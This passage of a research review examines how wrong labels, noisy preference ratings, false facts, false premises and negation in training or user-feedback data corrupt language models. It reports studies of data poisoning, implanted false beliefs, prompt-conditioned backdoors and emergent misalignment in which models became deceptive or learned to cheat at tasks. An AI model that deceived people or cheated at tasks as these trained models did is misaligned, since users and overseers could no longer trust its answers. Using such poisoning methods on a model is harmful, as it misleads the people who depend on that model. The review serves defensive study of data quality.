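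Real feedback is harder to learn from than the labels in this experiment. The random labels were added to the correct ones, whereas a flipped rating also removes a correct one. The team also picked the best of four learning rates at each noise level, which a developer could do only with a trustworthy test set. Noisier data required many more correct labels. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

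Timing helps to explain how a network can do both. Earlier work summarised in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found that networks learn the pattern in the correct labels first and memorise the exceptions later. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes the same order in language models trained to classify text with 40% of the labels randomly wrong. After one pass through the data, an estimate based on the models' internal layers put the share of wrong labels at 40% to 47%, close to the true figure, because the models had not yet learned the errors. After 20 passes, the estimate was only 1% to 12% in most cases, because the models had learned the wrong labels. Developers usually make only a few passes, which should give some protection against scattered mistakes.

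### Errors that agree with each other

Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favour one wrong answer. They used MNIST with 20 noisy labels for every correct one and made one wrong digit more common than the others. Accuracy hardly changed until that digit appeared as a label almost as often as the right one.

In a small dataset, consistent errors do damage at much lower error rates. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model with 395 million parameters to choose between options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. With 2,818 clean examples, its accuracy was 86.9%. Random errors in 10% of the labels made no detectable difference, while errors in 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and errors in 40% lowered it by 8.7. But when the wrong label in 20% of the examples was always the option most easily confused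 with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random errors at the same rate.

Khan and Misri ran each noise level only once. They chose the confusable options by looking at mistakes on the test questions, which may exaggerate the gap. They also did not test a fixed wrong option that was unlike the right one, so the harm could come from the errors agreeing with each other or from the wrong option resembling the right one. The MNIST experiments suggest that the agreement causes the harm, because errors that favoured dissimilar digits did at least as much harm as errors that favoured similar ones.

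Wrong labels were also worse than missing ones. Training on three-quarters of the clean examples gave 87.0%, as good as the full set, and training on half gave 84.8%. So most of the 3.4 points lost at 20% noise must come from the model learning from the wrong labels. A developer who could find the wrong examples would get better results by deleting them than by leaving them in.

Wrong labels may do more harm when there are fewer possible wrong answers, since in a task with two classes every wrong label favours the one other class. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that flipping 40% of the labels in a task of judging whether reviews are positive or negative lowered GPT-2's score from 91.3% to 75.5% and Llama-2's from 94.1% to 85.1%. In translation, where the wrong target was an unrelated sentence, the same share of errors lowered Llama-2's score only from 52.0 to 50.4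 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. This comparison is rough because the scales differ, and GPT-2, which could barely translate to begin with, lost more than half its translation score. Llama-2's question-answering score was also erratic, at 79.0 with 20% wrong answers, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%, so these figures don't establish an exact threshold.

Real human errors are often closer to the consistent kind because annotators get the same hard examples wrong. The error rate can also be high. In the worst set of human labels that *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* used for one collection of news articles, 37.8% were wrong. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found that the language model BERT withstood artificial noise but did much worse under realistic noise that depends on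 the input. Their paper, *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, also reports that training methods designed for noisy labels did not always help and sometimes made BERT less accurate.

### Noisy ratings in preference tuning

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong ratings affect DPO. To determine which of two answers was better, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on existing preference data and treated its scores as the truth. T5-Large, a smaller model with 770 million parameters, wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the team grouped into four pairs. They then labelled the pairs with a chosen error rate, from 5% to 50%, and trained T5-Large on them. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant.

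The experiments compared three kinds of error. *Random noise* flips each label with the same probability. *Stochastic noise* makes errors more likely when the two answers are close in quality, as a hesitant human rater might. *Gaussian noise* adds a random error to each answer's score before comparing the two, which imitates an inaccurate reward model.

The measure was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the tuned model's answer scored higher than the answer of the model before tuning. A win rate of 50% means that tuning made the model neither better nor worse. While the error rate was below 30%, another 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30. Tuning still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it slightly worse when half were.

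This is roughly the shape theory suggests. Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it, but the amount of data needed to recover it grows ever faster as the error rate nears one half. A dataset large enough for 30% noise may be far too small for 45%. Gao and colleagues collected published error rates for crowd workers that range from 19% to 37%, so many real datasets probably fall on the flatter part of the curve, but not far from the steep part.

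At equal rates, the three kinds of noise did similar harm, but none was aimed at a chosen falsehood, so factors other than the error rate may still matter. Below a 50% error rate, the better answer in each pair was always more likely to win. A campaign aimed at one question could make the worse answer more likely to win on that question while barely changing the overall error rate or the win rate. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about deliberate poisoning, though it is good evidence about careless raters. It also used a small model and labels from a simulated rater.

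Gao and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm caused by the noise. Holding the model closer to its reference copy did not help, and stronger dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made the results worse. Discarding pairs whose two answers had similar scores helped only against stochastic and Gaussian noise, where most errors fall on close pairs. There, a filter that removed more than half of the data still produced a consistent improvement. Filtering did not help against random flips, because they affect clear and close pairs alike, so the error rate among the remaining pairs stayed the same. Very strict filtering hurt performance under all three kinds of noise because it left too little data.

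The filter used the same reward model that determined which labels counted as correct. A developer with such a model could relabel every pair correctly. Filtering with a realistic, less accurate model would probably help less than these results suggest.

### Wrong answers as training targets

Developers can also turn feedback into answers for a model to imitate, for example by fine-tuning on replies that users liked. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) varied the share of wrong answers in such training data in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10% to 90% of the answers in each set correct. Some runs used obvious errors, such as advice to put all one's money into high-risk stocks. Others used subtle errors, such as the claim that US patents still go to whoever invented first. The code runs used only obvious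 errors. A language model then graded each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions in the same domain.

The abstract calls the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data on performance dramatic, but the results section calls it insignificant. The detailed counts support the results section. The table gives the percentage of graded answers that were poor or dangerous. The last three columns give the number for obvious errors first, then the number for subtle errors.

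| Wrong training answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o without fine-tuning) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| 75% | 29 | 58 / 6 | 56 / 22 | 41 / 10 |
| 90% | 49 | 85 / 67 | 77 / 84 | 90 / 85 |

These percentages come from the raw counts because the paper's summary column is unreliable. It shows zero in most rows that contain no bad answers. The paper also lists only about 50 graded answers, instead of 100, for each of the finance and health runs with subtle errors.

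When up to a quarter of the training answers were wrong, the retrained model gave bad answers about as rarely as the original GPT-4o. When half were wrong, at most one in ten of its answers was bad. One likely reason is that correct answers to similar questions support each other, while wrong ones differ. When 50% or 75% of the training answers were wrong, subtle errors seem to have done less harm than obvious ones, but the grader, itself a language model, may have missed some of the subtle errors.

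Small amounts of wrong data might still have lowered the quality of the good answers, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Ouyang and colleagues plot the original GPT-4o as their "100% correct" point and never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct answers. On finance, the grader rated 89 of the original model's answers excellent, compared with 16 from the version trained with 10% obvious errors and 17 from the version trained with 50%. Since the share of errors made so little difference, fine-tuning itself probably caused most of the drop, perhaps because the correct training answers were plainer than what GPT-4o normally writes.

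The study may also have missed some damage because it generated answers at a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks its most probable next token. SFT tends to reproduce the proportions in its data, so a model trained on 25% wrong answers might give a fair number of them at the higher temperatures that deployed chatbots usually use. The study did not measure belief margins.

### Misbehaviour outside the trained subject

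Ouyang and colleagues also asked their models questions largely unrelated to the training data. When 90% of the finance answers were wrong, the grader judged 22.5% of replies harmful after training on obvious errors and 38.9% after training on subtle ones. For law, the figures were 29.7% and 46.5%. When half or fewer of the answers were wrong, the rates for both finance and law fell to zero. The code models gave no harmful replies at any share. The health table repeats the finance figures exactly, so it can't be used as evidence.

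Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*. The threshold was lower in other experiments. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that mixed right and wrong answers. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Misaligned replies appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. On average, subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones.

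Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", that was stronger in all of their misaligned models. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the data was wrong, while the model's replies still scored zero for misalignment. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, also became misaligned when they trained it by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This is relevant to feedback because a reward contains much less information than a written answer. But the grader always rewarded errors, so the experiment doesn't show what share of bad rewards would be enough to cause misalignment.

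The lowest threshold comes from *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary instruction data. Its honesty test compares a model's answers to plain questions with what it says under pressure, for instance when it has to sell a harmful product. With 1% wrong advice, the honesty score fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, relative to the original models. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed at the shares tested (5% to 20%), so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the drop in honesty.

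Results on a separate deception test were less consistent. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no wrong advice, 23.5% with 20%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Hu and colleagues conclude that Llama needs about 30% wrong advice to become clearly more deceptive, but the percentages fit a test of about 180 questions, so the rise at 30% amounts to roughly nine answers, and it had mostly disappeared at 50%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty from 1% to 5% bad data, in what seem to be very similar experiments, and says that lowering the share weakens the effect without removing it.

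Hu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to real retraining on user feedback, a simulation of people seeking support from an AI therapist. They used a language model to play the users and rate Llama's replies, and varied the share of "biased" users, whose views could lead them to reward unethical replies. They then fine-tuned Llama on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations, or used KTO with the 10,000 lowest-rated ones as negative examples.

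With SFT, the deception rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% when 10% were biased, 28.8% at 20%, 33.5% at 50% and 36.5% when all were. The trend is convincing at high shares of biased users, but the rise at 10%, which the paper emphasises, amounts to only four or five answers. With KTO, the rate was nearly flat, at 31.1% with 10% biased users and 32.2% when all were. With no biased users, the KTO figures are identical to the SFT figures, so KTO may lack its own baseline.

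### Why the thresholds differ

Estimates range from 1% to 75%, so they cannot all describe one general limit, and the kind of wrong answer explains part of the difference. In Qwen2.5 models, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found broad misalignment in 21.7% of replies after training on bad medical advice, 13.9% after risky financial advice and 6.4% after dangerous advice on extreme sports. Insecure code had almost no effect. The most openly harmful data was not the most damaging, so a filter that removes only the worst-looking answers could leave more influential ones in place.

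The same number of wrong answers can also do very different amounts of harm, depending on which ones are used. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its replies to unrelated questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of that advice, or about 295 examples, produced a slightly higher rate. When they instead chose the examples by estimated influence, the rate ranged from about 20% to 60%.

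These runs contained no good advice, unlike the mixtures that Wang and colleagues used. Paulo and colleagues found that around 300 bad answers were enough to cause misalignment when the model saw nothing else. In the GPT-4o experiment, about the same number of bad health answers among 5,700 good ones caused no visible misalignment. Here the share of bad answers seems to matter as well as the number, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models and graders differ.

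The wording of the test prompts can matter more than the share of bad training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat. On ordinary questions, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's replies and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The team also asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answers like Python code. With only 20% insecure code, misaligned replies then rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code.

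The models had apparently learned to link the bad behaviour to contexts that looked like the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues showed this more clearly in another experiment, in which they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a general question about making money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. If wrong ratings in user feedback are concentrated in one topic or style of prompt, a standard safety test could therefore miss the misalignment they cause.

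Adding good data may even strengthen the link between a prompt and bad behavior. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes 17 training sets of 970 examples each. The share of examples that taught Qwen3-8B to cheat at its tasks ranged from 0% to 100%. The bad examples carried one system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), and the clean ones carried another. Under the clean examples' prompt, between 3.2% and 5.9% of replies were misaligned in every run. But clean examples that contrast with the bad ones can create a backdoor that the bad ones alone would hardly have produced, because the contrast teaches the model when to misbehave. A developer who responds to suspected poisoning by collecting more good feedback should therefore also test the model on prompts that resemble the suspicious ones.

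## Experiments with false premises, false facts and negated statements

Retraining a language model on a repeated falsehood can replace a fact it used to get right. In an experiment that varied the share of false texts about each fact, wrong answers rose roughly in proportion to that share. Models can also learn to correct false premises or to go along with them, depending on which the training texts do. Negation is the least understood of the three corruptions. Researchers have shown many times that language models handle "not" badly, but nobody appears to have retrained one on negated statements and tested it on the original facts.

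### Repeating a false answer

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on false versions of well-known facts. They paired each question with its true answer and a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France, or a puck and a ball for what hockey players hit. Each answer appeared in many short texts in the style of news reports, encyclopedia entries, forum posts, social media and academic papers. To save computing time, they trained on only 52 of the 212 items in the full collection. They used poison ratios of 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%.

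The experiments used continued pretraining, which trains a model to predict every token of ordinary text. This resembles SFT without the mask that excludes the prompt from the loss, so the model is trained to reproduce a false premise wherever it appears in a text. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to retraining on stored answers, but a poor guide to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

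Churina and colleagues measured the belief margin and sorted the models' written answers into correct, false and ambiguous (matching neither candidate). The table gives the range of false answers across the four model sizes. The third column gives the 3-billion-parameter model's average margin at the end of training, counting only the first token of each answer. The last column gives the margin that theory predicts for SFT, where the model gives each answer exactly as often as the texts do.

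| Texts with the false answer | False answers from the models | Average margin | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 | +2.2 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 | no lower limit |

The highest rate was about 64%, in the largest model. The abstract reports "over 55%" for all poison ratios from 50% to 100%, but the measured rate at a 50% poison ratio was about half that.

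These rates understate the effect a little, because 25% to 35% of answers were ambiguous at every ratio. When 10% of the texts were false, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 64% correct answers and 8% false ones, so 11% of its clear answers were false. At 50%, an estimated 36% to 51% of clear answers were false. The share of false answers among the clear ones roughly matched the share of false texts, and a small minority of false texts did not make most clear answers false.

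The training data contained only texts about these 52 items. A 10% ratio therefore means that 10% of the training text about hockey pucks was false, which corresponds to the share of wrong ratings on one question rather than in a whole feedback dataset. The experiment doesn't show how much a large volume of unrelated data would weaken the effect. It also used a lot of text, about 12 million tokens in a full run (about 12,000 steps of 1,024 tokens), or more than 200,000 for each fact.

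Some of the "false" texts were also partly true. In the published examples for the puck question, the news report and the social media post both describe street hockey, which people often play with a ball. A model that learned from them to associate hockey with balls was learning something true of street hockey.

The models' answers tended to stay the same for long stretches of training and then switch suddenly. When all the texts were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues give this as 100,000 tokens, but at the 1,024 tokens per step they report, it is about a million. Part of the suddenness may come from the measure, since the answer switches abruptly when the belief margin crosses zero, even if the margin has declined steadily.

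To locate the change within the network, the team converted the internal state at each layer into a provisional answer. At poison ratios of 50% and above, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in the last dozen of the 3-billion-parameter model's 36 layers. When a poisoned model was asked for the fastest animal, it still ranked "cheetah" above "tiger" two-thirds of the way through its layers, then the order reversed. Copying a clean model's internal state into a late layer of the poisoned model restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and worked less well where the preference for the false answer was strong. This helps locate the damage, but it doesn't show that the poisoned model still stored the right answer, since the copied state may already have contained it.

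The detailed results only partly support the abstract's further claim that the damage is specific, with no loss of overall performance. Scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, fell sharply, and much further than after the same training on true texts, although scores on tests of truthfulness and agreement with human preferences mostly held steady. At first, the models could produce fluent explanations for their false answers, such as that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. After more than 1,000 training steps, the false answers remained, but the explanations often broke down into fragments and repetition. A developer would probably notice this breakdown, so the earlier stage is more worrying.

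### How deeply a false fact can take hold

A model that repeats a false sentence may still reason from the truth when the question changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by implanting false facts. They used a language model to write 40,000 varied documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated one false claim as true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried a persuasive system prompt and AlphaEdit, a method that directly alters the parts of a network linked to a fact.

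One of the 24 claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The team asked the fine-tuned model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They checked whether each response fitted the false temperature. They also told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

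Claims implanted through documents generally affected these indirect tasks, and the model usually kept them when challenged. Claims in the system prompt also affected the tasks, but the model often gave them up under pressure. AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. More reasoning time did not help the model reject the false claims. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B sometimes mentioned that 350°F was the usual advice but still settled on 450°F.

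Plausible falsehoods, such as false accounts of recent events, held up well, but claims that contradicted basic science were brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a smaller model's internal activity to tell true statements from implanted falsehoods. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

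A developer therefore can't rely on asking a retrained model to check its own answers. The false belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia is probably easier to correct than a false report about an obscure recent event, because so much other knowledge contradicts it. Users would also find it hard to reproduce the experiment's training conditions. Slocum and colleagues found that variety among the documents was a major reason the beliefs spread to new tasks, and that simple paraphrases worked less well. A thousand thumbs-ups for the same short answer contain very little variety. The experiment also included no documents that supported the true facts, whereas real feedback would usually include some correct answers.

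The damage can also spread to facts that the poisoner never mentioned. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a similar experiment on two smaller models. The 3-billion-parameter model consistently adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction, but some unrelated beliefs also changed. The 8-billion-parameter model kept unrelated beliefs more stable but did not always adjust the related ones. If this pattern holds generally, poisoning a smaller model is more likely to cause side effects that an ordinary test can detect. However, Slocum and colleagues found that implanting false facts worked better in larger models, so being larger does not protect a model against the targeted falsehood.

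In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on a popular dataset for training language models by inserting false medical information. Their main finding, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, was that even a small amount of misinformation in the dataset can produce a harmful model. This does not necessarily conflict with the roughly proportional effect in the Qwen2.5 experiments, because a tiny share of a web-sized dataset can still be a large share of its text about one drug or treatment. However, the attack concerned text collected from the web, and an attacker would have far less control over the wording if a company were retraining on ratings.

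### Learning to accept or correct a false premise

Models often accept a false premise in a question even when they answer correctly if asked about the premise directly. Hu and colleagues asked several large models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. GPT-3 said they are, but correctly answered no when asked whether tigers lay eggs. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) measured the same gap on a larger scale. Llama-2-13b answered all 4,004 direct questions correctly, but only 24.3% of the matching questions with false premises.

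Newer models do better but still often accept false presuppositions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports that a GPT model rejected 84% of them, while a Llama model accepted 50% and a Mistral model accepted 92%. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that models trained to reason before answering were only 2% to 11% more accurate than other models and failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false presuppositions. How strongly the user expressed the false belief also affected the reasoning models' responses.

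These rates matter for retraining because the replies in a feedback log come from the model itself, so a thumbs-up on a reply that accepts a false premise is enough to create a bad training example. A user who is confident but mistaken is more likely to get such a reply, and perhaps more likely to approve of it.

Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can help models detect false premises. Their annotators explained what was wrong with each question, then edited it as little as possible to make its premise true. The small edits made it harder for a model to succeed by learning the style of trick questions. After training on 256 questions with false premises, models with more than a billion parameters distinguished true from false premises with over 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

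The training also made the models object to ordinary questions. Mixing some ordinary questions back into the training data largely fixed this. The resulting model caught 86.7% of false premises and wrongly objected to 1.4% of general questions. The false premises were obvious, though, such as the idea that the sun has eyes. The trade-off is worse with harder questions. Wang and colleagues calculated that the methods they tested lower overall accuracy when true premises appear as often as they do in practice.

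Training can also make a model more likely to accept false facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a single fine-tuning run on synthetic documents about many different false facts. Each document began with a marked statement of the false fact it assumed. The aim was to make the model treat any false fact in that position as something it had learned in its original training, even if the fact was not in the fine-tuning data. This worked nearly as well as implanting each fact separately on some tests, but less well on others. The model accepted more false facts as the number of facts in training grew.

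This suggests that a model can learn to accept false premises in general. Training on many feedback replies that go along with mistakes about history, medicine and geography might therefore make the model more likely to accept false premises on other subjects too. But the statement in the experiment always carried the same marker, so the effect may not extend to premises hidden in ordinary questions. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same questions and vary the proportion of replies that accept the false premise rather than correct it. No published study appears to have done this.

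### Why "not" can strengthen what it denies

Suppose a developer uses SFT to train a model on the false sentence "The capital of Australia is not Canberra". This makes the model more likely to predict "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is not". That context differs by one word from "The capital of Australia is", so the model may represent the two similarly and apply what it learns in one to the other.

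A simplified calculation shows how. Let $c$ be the plain context and $c'$ the one with "not", and let $h(c)$ and $h(c')$ be the lists of numbers that represent them in the model's last layer. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying this list by a set of weights for that word, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If one training step of size $\alpha$ changes only these weights, learning "Canberra" in the negated context changes its score in the plain context by

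$$\Delta z_{\text{Canberra}}(c) = \alpha\,\big(1-p(\text{Canberra}\mid c')\big)\;h(c)\cdot h(c').$$

The scores of all other words move in the opposite direction when the last factor is positive. That factor is large if the model represents the two contexts similarly, and zero if it represents them as fully separate. When it is large, training on a sentence that denies the fact makes "Canberra" more likely after "The capital of Australia is".

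The same sentence also has an opposing effect, because it trains the model to write "not" after "is". This takes probability away from the cities, with the most likely city losing the most. The calculation alone therefore can't show whether the flip makes "Canberra" more or less likely overall.

The word order of a stored reply also affects what the model learns. If the reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Canberra is not the capital", SFT trains the model to begin its answer with "Canberra". A belief margin that counts only the first word would rise, even as the model learned to deny the fact. Similarly, a truthful correction that begins "Sydney is not the capital" trains the model to start its answer with "Sydney".

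Early language models behaved as though "not" made little difference. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested several models on sentences with a missing word, with and without a negation. BERT, a model that learns by filling in such gaps, completed both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with "fly". In most of the datasets, the models ranked the possible words in almost the same order for both versions. Sentences about capitals were a partial exception. After "The capital of X is not", the top choices were words such as "listed" and "known" instead of cities, probably because people rarely write about which city isn't a capital.

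Just mentioning a wrong answer could also cause BERT to make errors. Putting "Talk?" in front of "Birds can ..." changed its completion from "fly" to "talk". On questions that BERT had answered correctly, adding a wrong answer to which it already gave a high probability lowered its accuracy by more than 60 points in most datasets. Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models relied mostly on which words occur together.

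Making models larger did not at first solve the problem with negation. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that the smallest version of GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, did best on a test of negated facts, and suggests that larger versions did worse because they had memorised more of their training text. When a negated statement came right after its plain version, the models repeated the plain version's answer much more often.

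### What newer models do with "not"

Negation affects current models' predictions, but often too weakly to change the answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of sentences, such as "An animal that can fly is a ..." and the same sentence with "cannot". For each sentence, they checked which of two words the model gave a higher probability. The models favored the correct word in 92% to 97% of the plain sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, close to the 50% expected by chance. Yet adding the negation moved the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs.

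The team found that some late parts of the network pushed the answer back towards the word that usually accompanies the subject, so a model might answer "bird" for an animal that cannot fly. Switching off attention in the later layers, which stops them from drawing on earlier words, raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%. In versions of the model OLMo 2 saved during its original training, accuracy on negated sentences fell steeply early on and then partly recovered. This pattern fits the idea that a model first learns which words go together and only later learns how "not" affects them.

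Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found the same weakness in commercial models. They inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly. For example, after they negated "What is the capital of Spain?", any city except Madrid would have been a right answer. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. The open models were more likely to repeat their original answer when they had been more confident in it.

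The two teams disagree about the mechanism. Zhou and colleagues argue that models mainly build a representation of the opposite idea, so that "not gas" brings up "solid", and to a lesser extent suppress the original idea. Yoon and colleagues argue that models suppress the original answer and promote a default alternative of the same type, such as Paris for capital cities, regardless of the original answer. The teams may have reached different conclusions because they used different questions, since "gas", unlike "Madrid", has natural opposites. If Yoon and colleagues are right, a model that negated "Canberra" would fall back on its default capital, not necessarily on Sydney.

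Judging a negated statement seems to be easier than completing one. In tests described in *Represented but misread* (2026), the original versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 perfectly judged whether negated statements about geography were true. The original version of Apertus tended to judge true statements false and false ones true, even though its internal activity clearly separated the two. Further training on example answers corrected this. A retrained model might therefore pass a true-or-false test on negated facts and still mishandle them in its own sentences.

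### Training on negated text

Almost all of this evidence concerns how models read negation in a prompt, whereas a negation flip in feedback data changes what they learn. In the closest experiment, an early one, Kassner and Schütze trained BERT from scratch on an artificial language with 200 subjects and 20 adjectives in pairs of opposites. If the training text said that a subject was good, the model should have been able to infer that it was not bad. BERT reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen, both plain and negated, but got only 20% right when it had to infer the other form. When the researchers instead fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it reached 100% accuracy on new sentences.

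If modern models behave similarly, they would learn more from an explicit verdict on a statement than from the word "not" inside it. A thumbs-down on "Canberra is the capital" might do more damage than using the sentence "Canberra is not the capital" as an SFT target. This is a guess based on a small model and an artificial language, and later models were trained on far more examples of negation.

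Fine-tuning can teach a model to ignore negation. Sullivan's *It is not True that Transformers are Inductive Learners* studied models fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models learned to treat phrases like "it is not true that" as a distraction, and several still failed to learn the logic of such a phrase after extensive extra training. This could be a problem for data meant to correct false premises. For example, *CREPE* trained one model on false presuppositions with "It is not the case that" added in front, so that they looked like corrections. A model that ignored those opening words would learn the false claims.

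Developers can deal with this by changing the loss. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) added an unlikelihood term, which lowers the probability of a chosen word instead of raising it. They applied it to negated sentences, and BERT's error rate on a set of negated facts fell to 4%.

Yoon and colleagues compared unlikelihood with SFT, DPO and their own method, which applies a larger correction when the model is more confident in its original answer. They trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions and tested it on new questions from the same collection. The last column shows how varied the answers were. A value of 8% means that the most common answer in each category made up, on average, 92% of that category's replies.

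| Training | Changed its answer | New answer of the right type | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 99.7% | 91% |
| SFT | 97% | 100% | 8% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.9% | 54% | 75% |
| DPO | 100% | 43% | 74% |
| Yoon and colleagues' method | 97% | 99.9% | 87% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO almost always removed the original answer, but about half of the replacements were the wrong type of answer. This supports the prediction that making an answer less likely does not determine what replaces it. SFT produced replacements of the right type but relied on a few stock answers, and it made the model worse at rejecting the original answer when that was one of the stock answers.

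Accuracy on the plain questions barely changed, staying between 21% and 22% under every method. So a model can learn to reject "Madrid" when the question contains "not" without forgetting that Madrid is the capital of Spain. However, these were valid answers to negated questions. In a negation flip, the statement is false, and the question usually contains no "not" to help the model keep what it learns separate from the original fact.

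*From Theory to Practice* (Jhuma and Faisal, 2025) inserted false negations into examples, but its results can't support a conclusion. The study classified tweets about a respiratory virus as positive, negative or neutral. Each prompt contained five labelled tweets as a guide, and the researchers altered some of these by swapping in synonyms or changing "is" to "is not". They report that 67% of the predictions changed, but accuracy was only 33% with the original examples and 37% with the altered ones. Random guessing among three labels would be right about 33% of the time, and two rounds of guessing would disagree about 67% of the time. The paper also mentions that a placeholder function simulated the predictions "for demonstration purposes". Even if the predictions were real, the study would be weak evidence about negation flips in training data, because it mixes negations with synonyms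 and retrains nothing.

No published experiment appears to have retrained a language model on facts with "not" added or removed, varied the share of flipped statements, and then asked the plain questions. *Layer of Truth* has a similar design, but it corrupts facts by replacing one answer with another. Even its "negated" test format contains no "not" and asks whether the hockey object is a ball. A proper experiment would need to record the model's full answers as well as the belief margin, because a model that had learned to reply "Canberra is not the capital" could still score well on a test that checks only the first word.

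## Experiments in which users corrupt a model through feedback alone

Users can corrupt a retrained model even if they can only send messages and rate its replies. In small experiments, a few hundred dishonest ratings were enough to make a language model choose a false statement over an ordinary one, but not to make it repeat an invented fact when asked an open question. Hostile users can also ruin a classifier that learns from their labels, and the damage depends mostly on how many labels they falsify.

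### Six kinds of bad rater

SafetyMix, a benchmark from Meta, comes closest to comparing bad raters directly. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier to tell safe chat messages from unsafe ones, such as insults. Each training set contained 200 messages, supplied and labelled by about 20 simulated users. Half of the users were honest, and the other half all misbehaved in the same way. The messages came from paid workers, and the researchers corrupted the labels by fixed rules.

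The classifier's test set contained 1,000 ordinary messages with correct labels. The reported error rate is the average of the error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

| What the bad half of the users do | Wrong labels in the whole training set | Error |
|---|---|---|
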